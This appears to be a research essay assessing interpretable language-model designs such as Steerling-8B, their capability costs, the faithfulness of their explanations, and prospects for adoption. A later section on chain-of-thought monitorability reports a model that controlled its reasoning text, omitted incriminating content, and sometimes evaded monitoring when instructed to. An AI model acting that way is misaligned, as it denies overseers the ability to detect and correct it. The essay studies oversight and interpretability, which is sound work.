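Guide Labs has described the loss of capability in several ways. In an earlier post, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, it wrote that the loss "behaves like a fixed tax." In their online summary of the paper, Madsen and colleagues report "the same slope and a small constant gap" between interpretable and ordinary models. In the paper itself, the fixed offset is a change in the scaling exponents, which is not a constant gap.

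The exponent, *s*, determines how quickly a family's best loss falls as its compute budget, *C*, grows:

loss = *a* ÷ *C*ˢ

The paper's estimate of *s* is 0.060 for the ordinary autoregressive models and 0.070 for the interpretable ones. For diffusion models, the figures are 0.053 and 0.072. With ten times the compute, an autoregressive model's loss would fall by about 13% without the concept layer and 15% with it, and a diffusion model's would fall by about 11% and 15%. The margins of error do not overlap within either pair, so the slopes differ. The interpretable models start with a higher loss but catch up as compute increases.

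Madsen and colleagues attribute this trend to the concept library, which was the same size in every model in the study. It took up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling-8B, so the handicap it imposed on the interpretable models shrank as they grew. They don't claim that a concept layer eventually makes a model more capable, although the numbers would mean that if taken literally. Their explanation is convincing, but it also means that the study can't separate the shrinking handicap from any lasting loss of capability. The shrinking handicap could mask a small penalty that grows with scale.

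The compute an interpretable model needs to match an ordinary one depends heavily on which kind of offset is real. Suppose that the interpretable model's loss is 2% higher at 10²⁰ operations, and that the ordinary model improves with an exponent of 0.060. The 2% is only an illustration. The table shows how many times the ordinary model's compute the interpretable model would need to match it. The last column, 10²⁶ operations, is the threshold above which a model counts as a frontier model under California's 2025 AI safety law.

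| Kind of offset | At 10²⁰ operations | At Steerling-8B's compute | At 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss always 2% higher | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Loss always higher by the same amount | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Exponent lower by 0.010 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 24 |
| Exponent higher by 0.010, as in the autoregressive fits | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The phrase "fixed tax" fits the first row best, though even there a frontier developer would have to pay for 40% more compute. In the second row, the penalty grows because the same difference becomes a larger share of a shrinking loss. This penalty is worse than the table suggests, because some words are impossible to predict and the loss therefore can't fall to zero. Once the ordinary model came close enough to the minimum possible loss, no amount of compute would let the interpretable one match it.

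The last row implies that an interpretable frontier model would need only a fifth of the compute of an ordinary one, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from these exponents. The paper's estimates of the floor have a similar problem. They are 1.86 for ordinary autoregressive models and 1.19 for interpretable ones, but adding a concept layer can't make the text itself more predictable.

The forecast of Steerling-8B's loss described in the previous section doesn't settle the question either. It missed by 0.11 nats (the unit of loss), so the model gave the right word about 10% less probability, on average, than expected. That is a good forecast for a 250-fold jump in compute, but the error is 4% of the loss, twice the gap assumed in the table. The forecast also covers only interpretable models, and the study has no 8-billion-parameter model without a concept layer to compare with Steerling-8B.

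The study is therefore decent evidence that the loss in capability doesn't grow quickly as training compute increases to about 10²⁰ operations, but it provides little evidence about a model trained with hundreds of thousands of times as much compute.

### How Steerling-8B compares with other models

Benchmarks give a rougher comparison at full size. Madsen and colleagues set Steerling-8B's base model against six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on five tests of common sense and knowledge and two of maths. The averages for the two groups of tests below come from their scores:

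| Model | Year | Compute relative to Steerling-8B, as Guide Labs estimates it | Five general tests | Two maths tests | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 2026 | 1 | 61.8 | 26.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 2 | 64.0 | 8.7 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2023 | 2 | 64.3 | 11.7 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2025 | 2 | 66.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2024 | 4 | 76.9 | 43.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 2024 | 5 | 70.4 | 35.4 | 60.4 |
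| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 16 | 71.1 | 32.4 | 60.0 |

Guide Labs says that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of these models on average, which is roughly right, since the six average 57.8. But it beats only the two oldest, and only because of maths; it comes last on the five general tests. During the last stage of training, which added more maths, its score on GSM8K, a test of school maths word problems, rose from 14% to 44%, compared with 13% for Llama 2.

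The compute estimates may also make Steerling-8B look more efficient than it is. In February, Guide Labs said that the stronger models had used 2 to 10 times as much compute, and the paper raised the top figure to 16. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. By the rule in the previous section, Llama 2 used about 1.3 times as much compute as Steerling-8B, and Llama 3 used about 11 times as much.

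Guide Labs tested its own model but took the other scores from published reports, and those tests may have been set up differently. OLMo 2 scored 79.8 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, while no other model in the table scored above 53.2. A gap that large probably reflects differences in test format as well as model quality.

LLaDA is the most useful comparison because it is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Steerling-8B matches LLaDA on HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible endings for short passages, and beats it on everyday physical reasoning and science questions. But Steerling-8B is about 20 points behind on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and 26 points behind on GSM8K, a maths test. Madsen and colleagues attribute these weaknesses to too little maths in the training text and to hiding too many words. LLaDA also had more compute. The ten-point gap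 between the two models' averages reflects all of these causes and any effect of the concept layer, and the benchmarks can't separate them.

None of these models is close to the frontier. Training Steerling-8B took less than a thousandth of the 10²⁶ operations assumed above, and Kimi K2 Thinking, the open-weight model that Goodfire studied, has about 125 times as many parameters as Steerling-8B.

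### Why exposing only the last layer is cheap

Steerling-8B's concept layer takes only about 3% of the training compute, according to the paper's formula, partly because it leaves most of the model uninterpretable. The ordinary transformer beneath it can use superposition freely and runs efficiently on ordinary chips. OpenAI's weight-sparse models instead restrict every connection, which increases the compute they need by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

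Guide Labs found that a stricter version of its own design performs worse. In one test, Madsen and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and no residual, so that every prediction had to come entirely from concepts. Its loss was clearly worse throughout training than that of the version with a residual, and it scored about 31% on HellaSwag, compared with 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual cut the model's advantage over guessing by nearly half, and Guide Labs kept the residual.

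GPT-4 similarly lost capability when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaced its activations. In both cases, the loss came from discarding what the concepts or features didn't explain.

But Guide Labs also reports that removing the residual from Steerling-8B after training had only a small effect on several benchmarks. One possible reason is that Steerling-8B had a residual while it learned, whereas a model that never has one must rely on its concepts from the start of training, when its estimates of them are poor. Training sometimes blanked out Steerling-8B's residual, and did so more often in the final stage. If this explanation is right, a developer could phase out the residual late in training and get a strict concept bottleneck with little loss of capability. That would be a much stronger result than the present one, and it seems worth testing.

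In another small test, Guide Labs saved parameters by compressing the directions of the discovered concepts to about a fifteenth of their size. Capability didn't suffer, but the model became less interpretable, as the share of each score that came from concepts fell from about 90% to 80%.

A similar choice would arise if the concept library grew. Madsen and colleagues expect the concept layer to take up less than 1% of the parameters in a frontier model, but this assumes that the number of concepts stays the same, and they also hope to reach millions. In the present design, each labelled concept needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, so a million concepts would need 8.2 billion parameters, as many as the rest of Steerling-8B. Compression would remove most of those parameters, but the small test suggests that the concepts might then account for less of the output.

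The study also doesn't measure how much capability a developer gives up by switching from an autoregressive model to a diffusion model, because it compares each type only with its own interpretable version. The losses of the two types are not directly comparable, because researchers can calculate only an upper limit on the loss for diffusion models. The paper's floor estimate ranged from 1.9 to 3.4 depending on how they calculated that limit. A developer could avoid the switch by adding the concept layer to an autoregressive model, as Guide Labs did in the small runs, but that model would have no learned blank to use when someone asks which words in a prompt mattered.

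### Checking the result independently

All of these figures for Steerling-8B come from Guide Labs. Outsiders can rerun the benchmarks, because the model's weights are public. Repeating the scaling study would be much harder, because Guide Labs released the code for running the model but not for training it, and asks anyone who wants to train or fine-tune one to get in touch. Outsiders can still examine the design, and one reader of Guide Labs' announcement on LessWrong described Steerling-8B as basically a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder just before the output layer. That fairly describes where the readable part sits, although Guide Labs trains that part together with the rest of the model.

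The most informative missing experiment would be to train a second model on the same text and in the same way as Steerling-8B, but without the concept layer. It would need no concept labels, and at the A100 prices assumed earlier, the compute would cost roughly $180,000 to $360,000. If the second model scored close to Steerling-8B, most of the gap between Steerling-8B and other models would be due to data, compute and training mistakes, and Guide Labs' claim that the design gives up little capability would be much better supported. If it scored about as well as LLaDA, the concept layer would be responsible for most of the gap.

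## Whether built-in explanations are more faithful than recovered ones

A developer might accept a weaker or more expensive model if its explanations were more faithful than the ones researchers recover from ordinary models. An explanation should fit the behaviour researchers used to find it and also predict how the whole model responds to new inputs and deliberate changes. The method that produced it should find nothing when there is nothing to find. Methods for building interpretable models and methods for reverse-engineering ordinary ones have both failed these tests.

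### Many explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether reverse-engineering gives a single answer. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Logic gates can compute XOR in several ways. One set of gates could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, while another could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

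The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. They could read each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, which gives more than 45,000 explanations in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons where an intervention had the same effect as changing a step of the algorithm. Replacing "Texas" with "California" inside Claude is the same kind of check. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different matches in total, so even a perfect score on an intervention test doesn't show that an explanation is the only one.

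Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit method rose from 38 to 910,000. In a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Selecting for simplicity didn't narrow the circuits to one either.

A pragmatic reply is that an explanation can be useful for prediction and control even if others would work equally well. That is fine for reducing hallucinations but less reassuring for an auditor, because two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on an important untested one. Real models may also have fewer explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though there was no clear further drop after four gates. A language model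 performs far more than four tasks, but nobody has shown that this brings the number close to one.

### Readable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders can produce sensible-looking features even for networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. For each of 100 features per autoencoder, they had Llama 3.1 70B write a description and then use it to judge whether words marked in a text had activated the feature.

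In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The descriptions worked barely better than guessing in a control that gave the model new random numbers each time a word appeared.

The likely reason is that a random network still responds to the same word in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday" even though the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks generally stayed tied to one or a few words, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. Autoencoders therefore find something extra in trained networks, but the usual score doesn't measure it.

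*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar test that randomises parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. Some versions had fixed random directions for their features, and others had fixed random rules for when a feature activates. On real language models, these partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted edits to the model. The editing result is the most worrying, because such edits are supposed to separate real mechanisms from coincidences.

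One of the restricted versions could still learn a good deal, though. Its directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points, which is enough for each one to reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any direction that training pushes it towards. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This version's high scores are therefore weaker evidence against ordinary autoencoders than those of the fully frozen versions.

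### Circuits in weight-sparse models

Weight-sparse models need similar controls, because researchers still have to find their circuits by switching off the rest of the model. In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated Gao and colleagues' experiments using simple English stories instead of Python. The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, and some did on the third. The circuits looked readable but often didn't match what the full model was doing.

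In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" after a clause about a named person. As a control, the researcher changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, which makes no sense in English. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got more than 95% of these answers right, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. The nonsense task needed a larger circuit, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few for a task the model never learned.

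Other tests compared how the same parts behaved in the circuit and in the full model. One node detected questions in the circuit but not in the full model. One attention head attended to the person's name in the full model but gave every word equal weight in the circuit. The circuit still worked because it kept only signals that were strong for names, a shortcut that the full model didn't have.

The clearest failure involved sentences about two people, where the right pronoun depended on the first person's gender. The examples used to find the circuit always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on the second method alone. The researcher ran the search 100 times from different random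 starts, and 77 runs met the accuracy threshold, but many of the resulting circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun when the genders matched. The GPT-2 circuit that worked for two-person sentences and failed for three-person ones had the same weakness.

These results don't transfer directly to the original circuits, because Gao and colleagues set the switched-off nodes to their average values, while the researcher set them to zero to get smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuit for choosing a pronoun would then have had about 100 nodes.

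As noted earlier, the model does much worse without a circuit's nodes. This shows that the circuit matters, but its nodes could still do a different job in the full model. The bracket circuit is a better defence of recovered explanations, because it correctly predicted a mistake that the full model makes on long lists.

The replication criticises the search method and leaves open whether weight-sparse training is promising. One proposed fix is to switch off many combinations of the nodes outside the circuit, including combinations chosen to make the circuit fail. This would stop a circuit from passing just because the effects of the switched-off nodes happened to cancel out.

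*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (ICML 2026) avoids the problem of narrow tasks by studying single weights across all the training text. A language model writes a short description of when a weight matters, and the researchers check the description on text that model hasn't seen. They could interpret 17–35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5–9% in two dense ones.

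This is better evidence for sparsity than small circuits are, because the researchers didn't choose a task that suited the sparse models. It still leaves at least 65% of the nonzero weights unexplained. It also compares sparse models with the raw weights of dense ones, which researchers have mostly stopped trying to read directly. A stronger comparison would use the best features researchers can recover from a dense model.

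### What Steerling-8B's exact sum covers

Guide Labs makes the explanation part of the model's calculation, so there is no need to search for a circuit. In Steerling-8B, the contributions of the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual add up exactly to each word's score. Circuit tracing in ordinary models doesn't guarantee that the contributions it finds will add up exactly.

But the sum would be exact even with random concept directions, because the residual makes up any difference. A researcher could get an equally exact sum from an ordinary model by putting a sparse autoencoder just before the output layer and treating the autoencoder's error as a residual. The exactness matters only if the concepts account for most of the prediction and their names are accurate.

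Madsen and colleagues' 88% average for named and unnamed concepts together also counts the size of each contribution, regardless of whether it raises or lowers a word's score. Suppose the named concepts add 5 to the score, the unnamed ones subtract 4, and the residual adds 1. The score is 2, and half of it comes from the residual, yet by this measure the concepts account for 90%. Guide Labs removed the residual and saw little change on several benchmarks, which is better evidence that the residual matters little. Neither result shows how much the model relies on the named concepts.

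The sum also starts only after 32 ordinary layers. If a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's surname, the concept layer might correctly show that "credit risk" contributed to the refusal, but not that the earlier layers inferred credit risk from the surname.

Guide Labs has a separate method for finding which words in the prompt mattered. The method gradually changes each word's internal representation from a blank to its real value and adds up the effect on the output. This might show that the surname mattered, but not why. Training used only complete blanks and complete words, so the mixtures in between are unfamiliar to the model, although Madsen and colleagues say it was trained on the states along this path.

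In a LessWrong post about Guide Labs' release, a reader objected that training concepts to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts don't cause its decisions. The objection is partly mistaken, because each concept does contribute to the score. But in normal use, the residual compensates for poor concepts, so the labels could still describe a decision the lower layers would have made anyway. Guide Labs reduces this risk by blanking out the residual in some training steps, which forces the concepts to carry useful information.

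### Concept leakage

Researchers call it concept leakage when a concept also carries other information, as the "sports" concept does about gender. In the x-ray model, suppose the two networks train together and the model learns to give "bone spur" a value of 0.81 when the image also shows an unrelated sign of arthritis, and 0.79 when it doesn't. The second network can use that difference to improve its grade. A radiologist would see a value of about 0.8 in both cases and learn nothing about the other sign.

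Steerling-8B could learn to do the same because its concept strengths are also decimal numbers, and training rewards it for predicting words. To prevent this, Guide Labs fed the correct concept labels to the output layer instead of the model's own estimates. It did so every time at first, then about half the time, and had stopped by the end of the last training stage because no labels are available when people use the model. It kept training the concepts to match their labels, but that doesn't prevent their strengths from carrying extra information.

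The penalty for overlap between named and unnamed concepts doesn't prevent leakage either, because it adjusted only the unnamed concepts during the main training run. It couldn't, for example, remove hidden information about gender from a concept called "sports". None of the paper's four measures of interpretability tests for leakage directly.

Clarity, the chatbot built on Steerling-8B, may use a concept whose name doesn't fully describe its effect. Suppressing "Person-Role Nouns" made the chatbot's description of a computer scientist gender-neutral, though the name doesn't refer to gender. The concept may just make words such as "he" more likely, or it may encode a stereotype about who does which job. Someone deciding whether to use the model for hiring would need to know which.

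Guide Labs has checked whether its labels make sense to people. Annotators looked at the words most typical of a concept in the training text. They judged that the words formed a recognisable idea in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, they rated Guide Labs' labels 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for the names of similar concepts. The labels did well, but this was a test against the training text, so it can't show what else the finished model has stored under each label.

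### Steering as a reply

Guide Labs' answer to the charge that its concepts do nothing is that changing them changes what the model writes. Madsen and colleagues tested 72 randomly chosen concepts. Another language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it was written:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, before the last training stage | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
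| Describing the concept in the prompt, before the last stage | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before the last stage | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the last stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The concept directions clearly have an effect, though steering did no better than a prompt on the combined score. But the test provides little evidence about the exact sum. Guide Labs steers by adding a concept's direction in the ordinary layers below the concept layer, as other researchers do with directions recovered from ordinary models. The change then passes through layers that nobody can interpret, so simple addition no longer predicts the result. The last training stage also rewarded the model for responding to these additions and for using words typical of the concept. Successful steering therefore shows that users can control the model, but not what the concepts do without steering.

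Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a more practical test that used requests about weapons, self-harm and other dangerous subjects. Steerling-8B's base model gave harmful answers to 80% of them. The rate fell to 29% when Guide Labs suppressed harmful concepts and copied in the pattern of concept strengths for the sentence "I cannot help with that". The company says this worked better than training a Llama model of similar size on 10,000 corrected examples.

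Copying a refusal's whole pattern would probably work just as well if the concepts had no names. Suppressing only the concepts whose names sound dangerous would be a better test of the labels, but the 29% figure combines both methods. The post also doesn't report how often the same changes made the model refuse harmless requests. Guide Labs acknowledges that it has "only begun to stress-test" the approach.

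### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies compares an interpretable model with an ordinary one on the same task and the same faithfulness test, using the best available explanation for each. The ICML paper comes closest, but it uses raw weights for both models. Guide Labs compared steering against prompting and extra training, but not against a probe or sparse autoencoder on an ordinary model.

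The twin of Steerling-8B suggested in the previous section, trained on the same text without a concept layer, would allow a fair comparison. Two teams could study how the models use gender when assessing job applications, one using Steerling-8B's concepts and the other using any tool on the twin. Each team would have to predict how much its model's assessments of applications the team hadn't seen would change if the applicant's gender were different. Each would also have to look for the influence of a detail that the organisers had already found to make no difference to either model, so that a method that always finds an influence would fail.

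## Whether frontier developers would adopt an outside architecture

Even if an interpretable model won a fair comparison like that one, its design would make the strongest AI systems safer only if the companies that train them used it. Those companies have chips and software tuned to ordinary transformers, and years of experience with them. None of the posts that Guide Labs listed on its blog up to 29 October 2026 announces a frontier developer adopting its architecture.

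### What stands in the way

A developer would first want proof that the design works near the size of its own models. At the H100 speed and prices assumed earlier, a frontier run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million to $210 million. Even a test with a tenth of the compute would cost $14 million to $21 million. That is more than all the funding Guide Labs has announced, so the developer would have to pay for the test.

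The design also has to run efficiently on the developer's existing chips. Weight-sparse models run inefficiently on them, while Guide Labs' concept layer adds only about 3% to the training compute. Even a small loss of capability is expensive. If a design raised a model's loss by 2%, making up for it would take 40% more compute, which would add $56 million to $83 million to the cost of the frontier run. Elhage, Hume and colleagues discussed this problem in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), an Anthropic study from when the largest models cost only millions of dollars to train. They thought asking companies to pay millions more for an equally good model would be "a tough sell", even if it were dramatically more interpretable.

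Frontier developers train their models at length with reinforcement learning and expect them to handle very long documents. Long documents may be manageable, because Madsen and colleagues designed Steerling-8B to store its calculations for earlier blocks of text and reuse them, as ordinary models do. Reinforcement learning looks harder, because the usual methods need the probability that the model gave to its own answer, which a diffusion model such as Steerling-8B can generally only estimate. The training might also change what the model's concepts mean. Just teaching Steerling-8B to follow instructions nearly doubled the overlap between its known and discovered concepts.

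A developer that accepted all this would still have to wait for its next full training run, since most of these designs can't be added to a finished model. It would also have to rebuild much of the software that trains, runs and tests its models, while its competitors kept improving ordinary models. The developer would bear all the expense and delay of switching but share the safety benefit with everyone else, and its customers could leave if the new model were worse.

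### Changes that developers did adopt

Developers do change their architectures when there is enough to gain. In 2017, Google researchers described a sparse expert design for language models, also called mixture of experts, which lets a model have far more parameters without using them all for every word. Google had trained very large research models this way by 2021, and in February 2024 it said that its commercial model Gemini 1.5 used the design. The design is now common in large open-weight models such as Kimi K2 Thinking, which uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each word.

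State-space hybrids spread faster, though mostly among other companies. A state-space model keeps a running summary of the text, whereas an ordinary transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, so the state-space model needs much less computation to process long documents. Two academics published an influential version, Mamba, in December 2023. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released a model combining Mamba with transformer attention about four months later, and Nvidia has since trained several hybrids. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish too little about their architectures for outsiders to know whether they use such hybrids.

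Mamba shows that a design can succeed even if it comes from outside the large companies. But both changes were attractive because they saved compute, and neither made models easier to understand. They are also successes picked with hindsight, and developers have ignored many more proposals. Judging from cases like these, the chance that a frontier developer will adopt a design that noticeably reduces performance within five years, purely to make its models readable, seems to be below 5%.

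### Anthropic's trial of a more readable design

The closest precedent for an interpretable architecture is a small change that Elhage and colleagues tested in 2022. They worked at a frontier developer and wanted it to succeed, and Amodei helped judge the results. Under the counting rule used earlier, the work is classed as mixed because it changed the architecture to make models easier to reverse-engineer.

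They changed the model's activation function. Their version, called SoLU, is

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

Here *x* is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons, and softmax turns that list into shares that add up to 1, with nearly all of the total going to the largest inputs. An input of (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so large inputs suppress small ones. A signal spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size, while one concentrated in a single neuron, (4, 0, 0, 0), hardly changes. This encourages the network to represent each feature with its own neuron.

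SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a step that rescales each layer's output to a standard size fixed this. With that step, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size and trained less than 1% slower.

Evaluators spent a minute or two on each of 60 neurons from every SoLU model and 60 from its ordinary counterpart, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. With SoLU, the interpretable share rose from about 35% to 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 50-billion-parameter model. The difference in that largest model is about five neurons in 60, which could easily be chance.

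The rescaling step had also allowed superposition to return. SoLU weakened features spread over many neurons, but rescaling strengthened them again. Someone who looked only at the SoLU activations would miss these features and might think they understood the whole layer. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many neurons in early layers where they had previously made almost no progress.

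Anthropic's researchers later lost confidence in the test, since a neuron's strongest responses can share a theme while its weaker ones don't. They also found counterexamples that convinced them encouraging sparse activations wasn't enough to stop neurons being polysemantic, and turned to sparse autoencoders. As far as is publicly known, no commercial Claude model uses SoLU.

This history is discouraging for Guide Labs. SoLU failed because its gain in interpretability shrank as models grew and was partly illusory, not because Anthropic was unwilling to sacrifice performance. It barely reduced performance and ran well on existing chips. Proponents of other designs often concentrate on showing that their models are efficient, but they also need to show that the explanations remain good in a large model.

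### Readable reasoning

Frontier developers already rely on one kind of transparency that comes from how their models work. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before producing its next word. To solve a harder problem, it writes down intermediate results in text called the chain of thought, then reads them back and continues. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, developers adopted the chain of thought to make models more capable, and its value for safety was a coincidence.

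In 2025, researchers from several organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They recommended monitoring chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, though they accepted that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. They also warned that monitorability, meaning how well people can detect such signs from the text, might be fragile, and asked frontier developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* when OpenAI was accused of weakening monitorability.

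The accusation followed a report by The Information in September 2026 that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The technique runs text through some of the model's layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work before it has to write anything down. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the technique appeals commercially because it lets a smaller, cheaper model perform better. Pachocki didn't deny that OpenAI had used it, but said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

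That same week, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI said that preserving monitorability was still a core goal, but that it also needed auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought. The system card said OpenAI would accept no further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", which it didn't define, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*

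Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author, was working at OpenAI by then, and he attributed the decline to Astra's greater intelligence, not its architecture. Later research from OpenAI partly supports him. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. But some architectural changes also improve unwritten reasoning, so developers' design choices matter too. OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

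OpenAI researchers say they limited recurrent depth to keep Astra's reasoning legible, according to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*. If that is true, the company gave up some efficiency for transparency, which offers some encouragement to advocates of interpretable design. Still, it reportedly chose a technique that tends to make reasoning less legible, even though Korbak says monitoring currently has no good substitute. A company that takes this risk with monitoring, which it depends on, is unlikely to sacrifice much for an unproven interpretable architecture.

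The decline could increase demand for other ways of seeing what a model is doing. Demand would probably rise first for probes and other reverse-engineering tools, because they can be used on Astra as it is.

### Making adoption easier

The easiest option to adopt is a small module inside an otherwise ordinary model, such as Guide Labs' concept layer, which might take up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters and doesn't require a switch to diffusion. But SoLU was also easy to adopt, and that wasn't enough. A developer would want evidence that the module finds problems its existing tools miss. It isn't obvious that it would, because most of the computation is hidden in the layers below. If someone produced that evidence in a large model, the chance of adoption might rise to about one in four.

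Converting a finished model would avoid the cost of a new training run and might also provide the proof at scale. Adding a concept layer to the open model Kimi K2 Thinking, as in the test proposed earlier, would take about 1,300 H100-hours, or roughly $2,700 to $4,000. The real cost could be many times higher, because a trillion-parameter model must be spread across many machines, but a start-up could still afford it. Nobody has shown that the conversion works. For weight-sparse models, the bridges built by Gao and colleagues come closest, but they only help people study the dense model and leave it as opaque as before.

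Selling interpretable models to lenders or hospitals that have to explain their decisions would avoid competition with the strongest models. The sales could pay for larger interpretable models and help establish a track record. They wouldn't directly reduce the risk from a system like Astra, because the companies building such systems would carry on as before.

A law that applied to every developer could remove the competitive penalty. Winter argues in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks regulation may be needed to stop a race to the bottom on readable reasoning, according to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026).

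Existing commitments don't cover architecture. In September 2026, six American companies signed a White House accord, described in Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, with four voluntary commitments: to monitor their models, have an internal team oversee the monitoring, bring in outside assessors, and have a board committee receive the reports. The accord says it may make sense to turn these commitments into law eventually. Companies would also take a legal risk if they agreed among themselves to accept weaker but more interpretable models. A lawsuit already accuses four of them of breaching antitrust law by agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

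A law that named a particular architecture would be a mistake while nobody knows which one works best. A better law would require a result, such as detecting a given share of planted faults, and let each developer choose how to achieve it. Many developers would probably choose reverse-engineering, so even a strict law might do little for Guide Labs.

### Influence without adoption

Outside work can matter even if no frontier developer uses the architecture. SoLU, for example, was not adopted but still taught researchers something. Its performance recovered when the rescaling step let superposition back in, which Elhage and colleagues saw as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for the superposition hypothesis. That hypothesis later became the basis for work on sparse autoencoders. An outside group could contribute in the same way by publishing a failed design and explaining why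 it failed.

Outsiders can also develop measurements that apply to any model. For example, Guide Labs' requirement that an explanation predict the effect of an edit would be a reasonable test for Goodfire's tools. Goodfire can now run such tests on frontier models, because OpenAI's embedded assessors can access training checkpoints, source code and training data when an assessment needs them, according to thezvi.

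A working alternative would give regulators some bargaining power. A company can easily say that readable models are impossible when nobody has built a good one. If an outside group had trained one at moderate scale and published what it cost, the company would have to explain why it couldn't do the same. Steerling-8B is a start, but it is easy to dismiss because it hasn't been compared with an otherwise similar conventional model.

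This influence depends on outsiders being able to publish what they learn. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. But a model's architecture is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and evaluators may need to discuss it when judging how well people can monitor the model. The public learned about Astra's recurrent depth from an anonymous source, not from an evaluator's report.

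## What results should shift the division of effort

A researcher choosing a project, or a funder with a million dollars to spend, needs to know where one more person or dollar would achieve the most, not which approach is better overall. Reverse-engineering could be ten times as important as interpretable design and still be the worse choice for the next person, because so many people already work on it.

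### The value of one more researcher

Suppose that every doubling of the effort on a route adds the same amount of progress. The value of the work is then

value = *V* × ln(*e*)

where *e* is the number of people on the route and *V* is its importance. One more person adds about *V* ÷ *e*, so the tenth person adds ten times as much as the hundredth.

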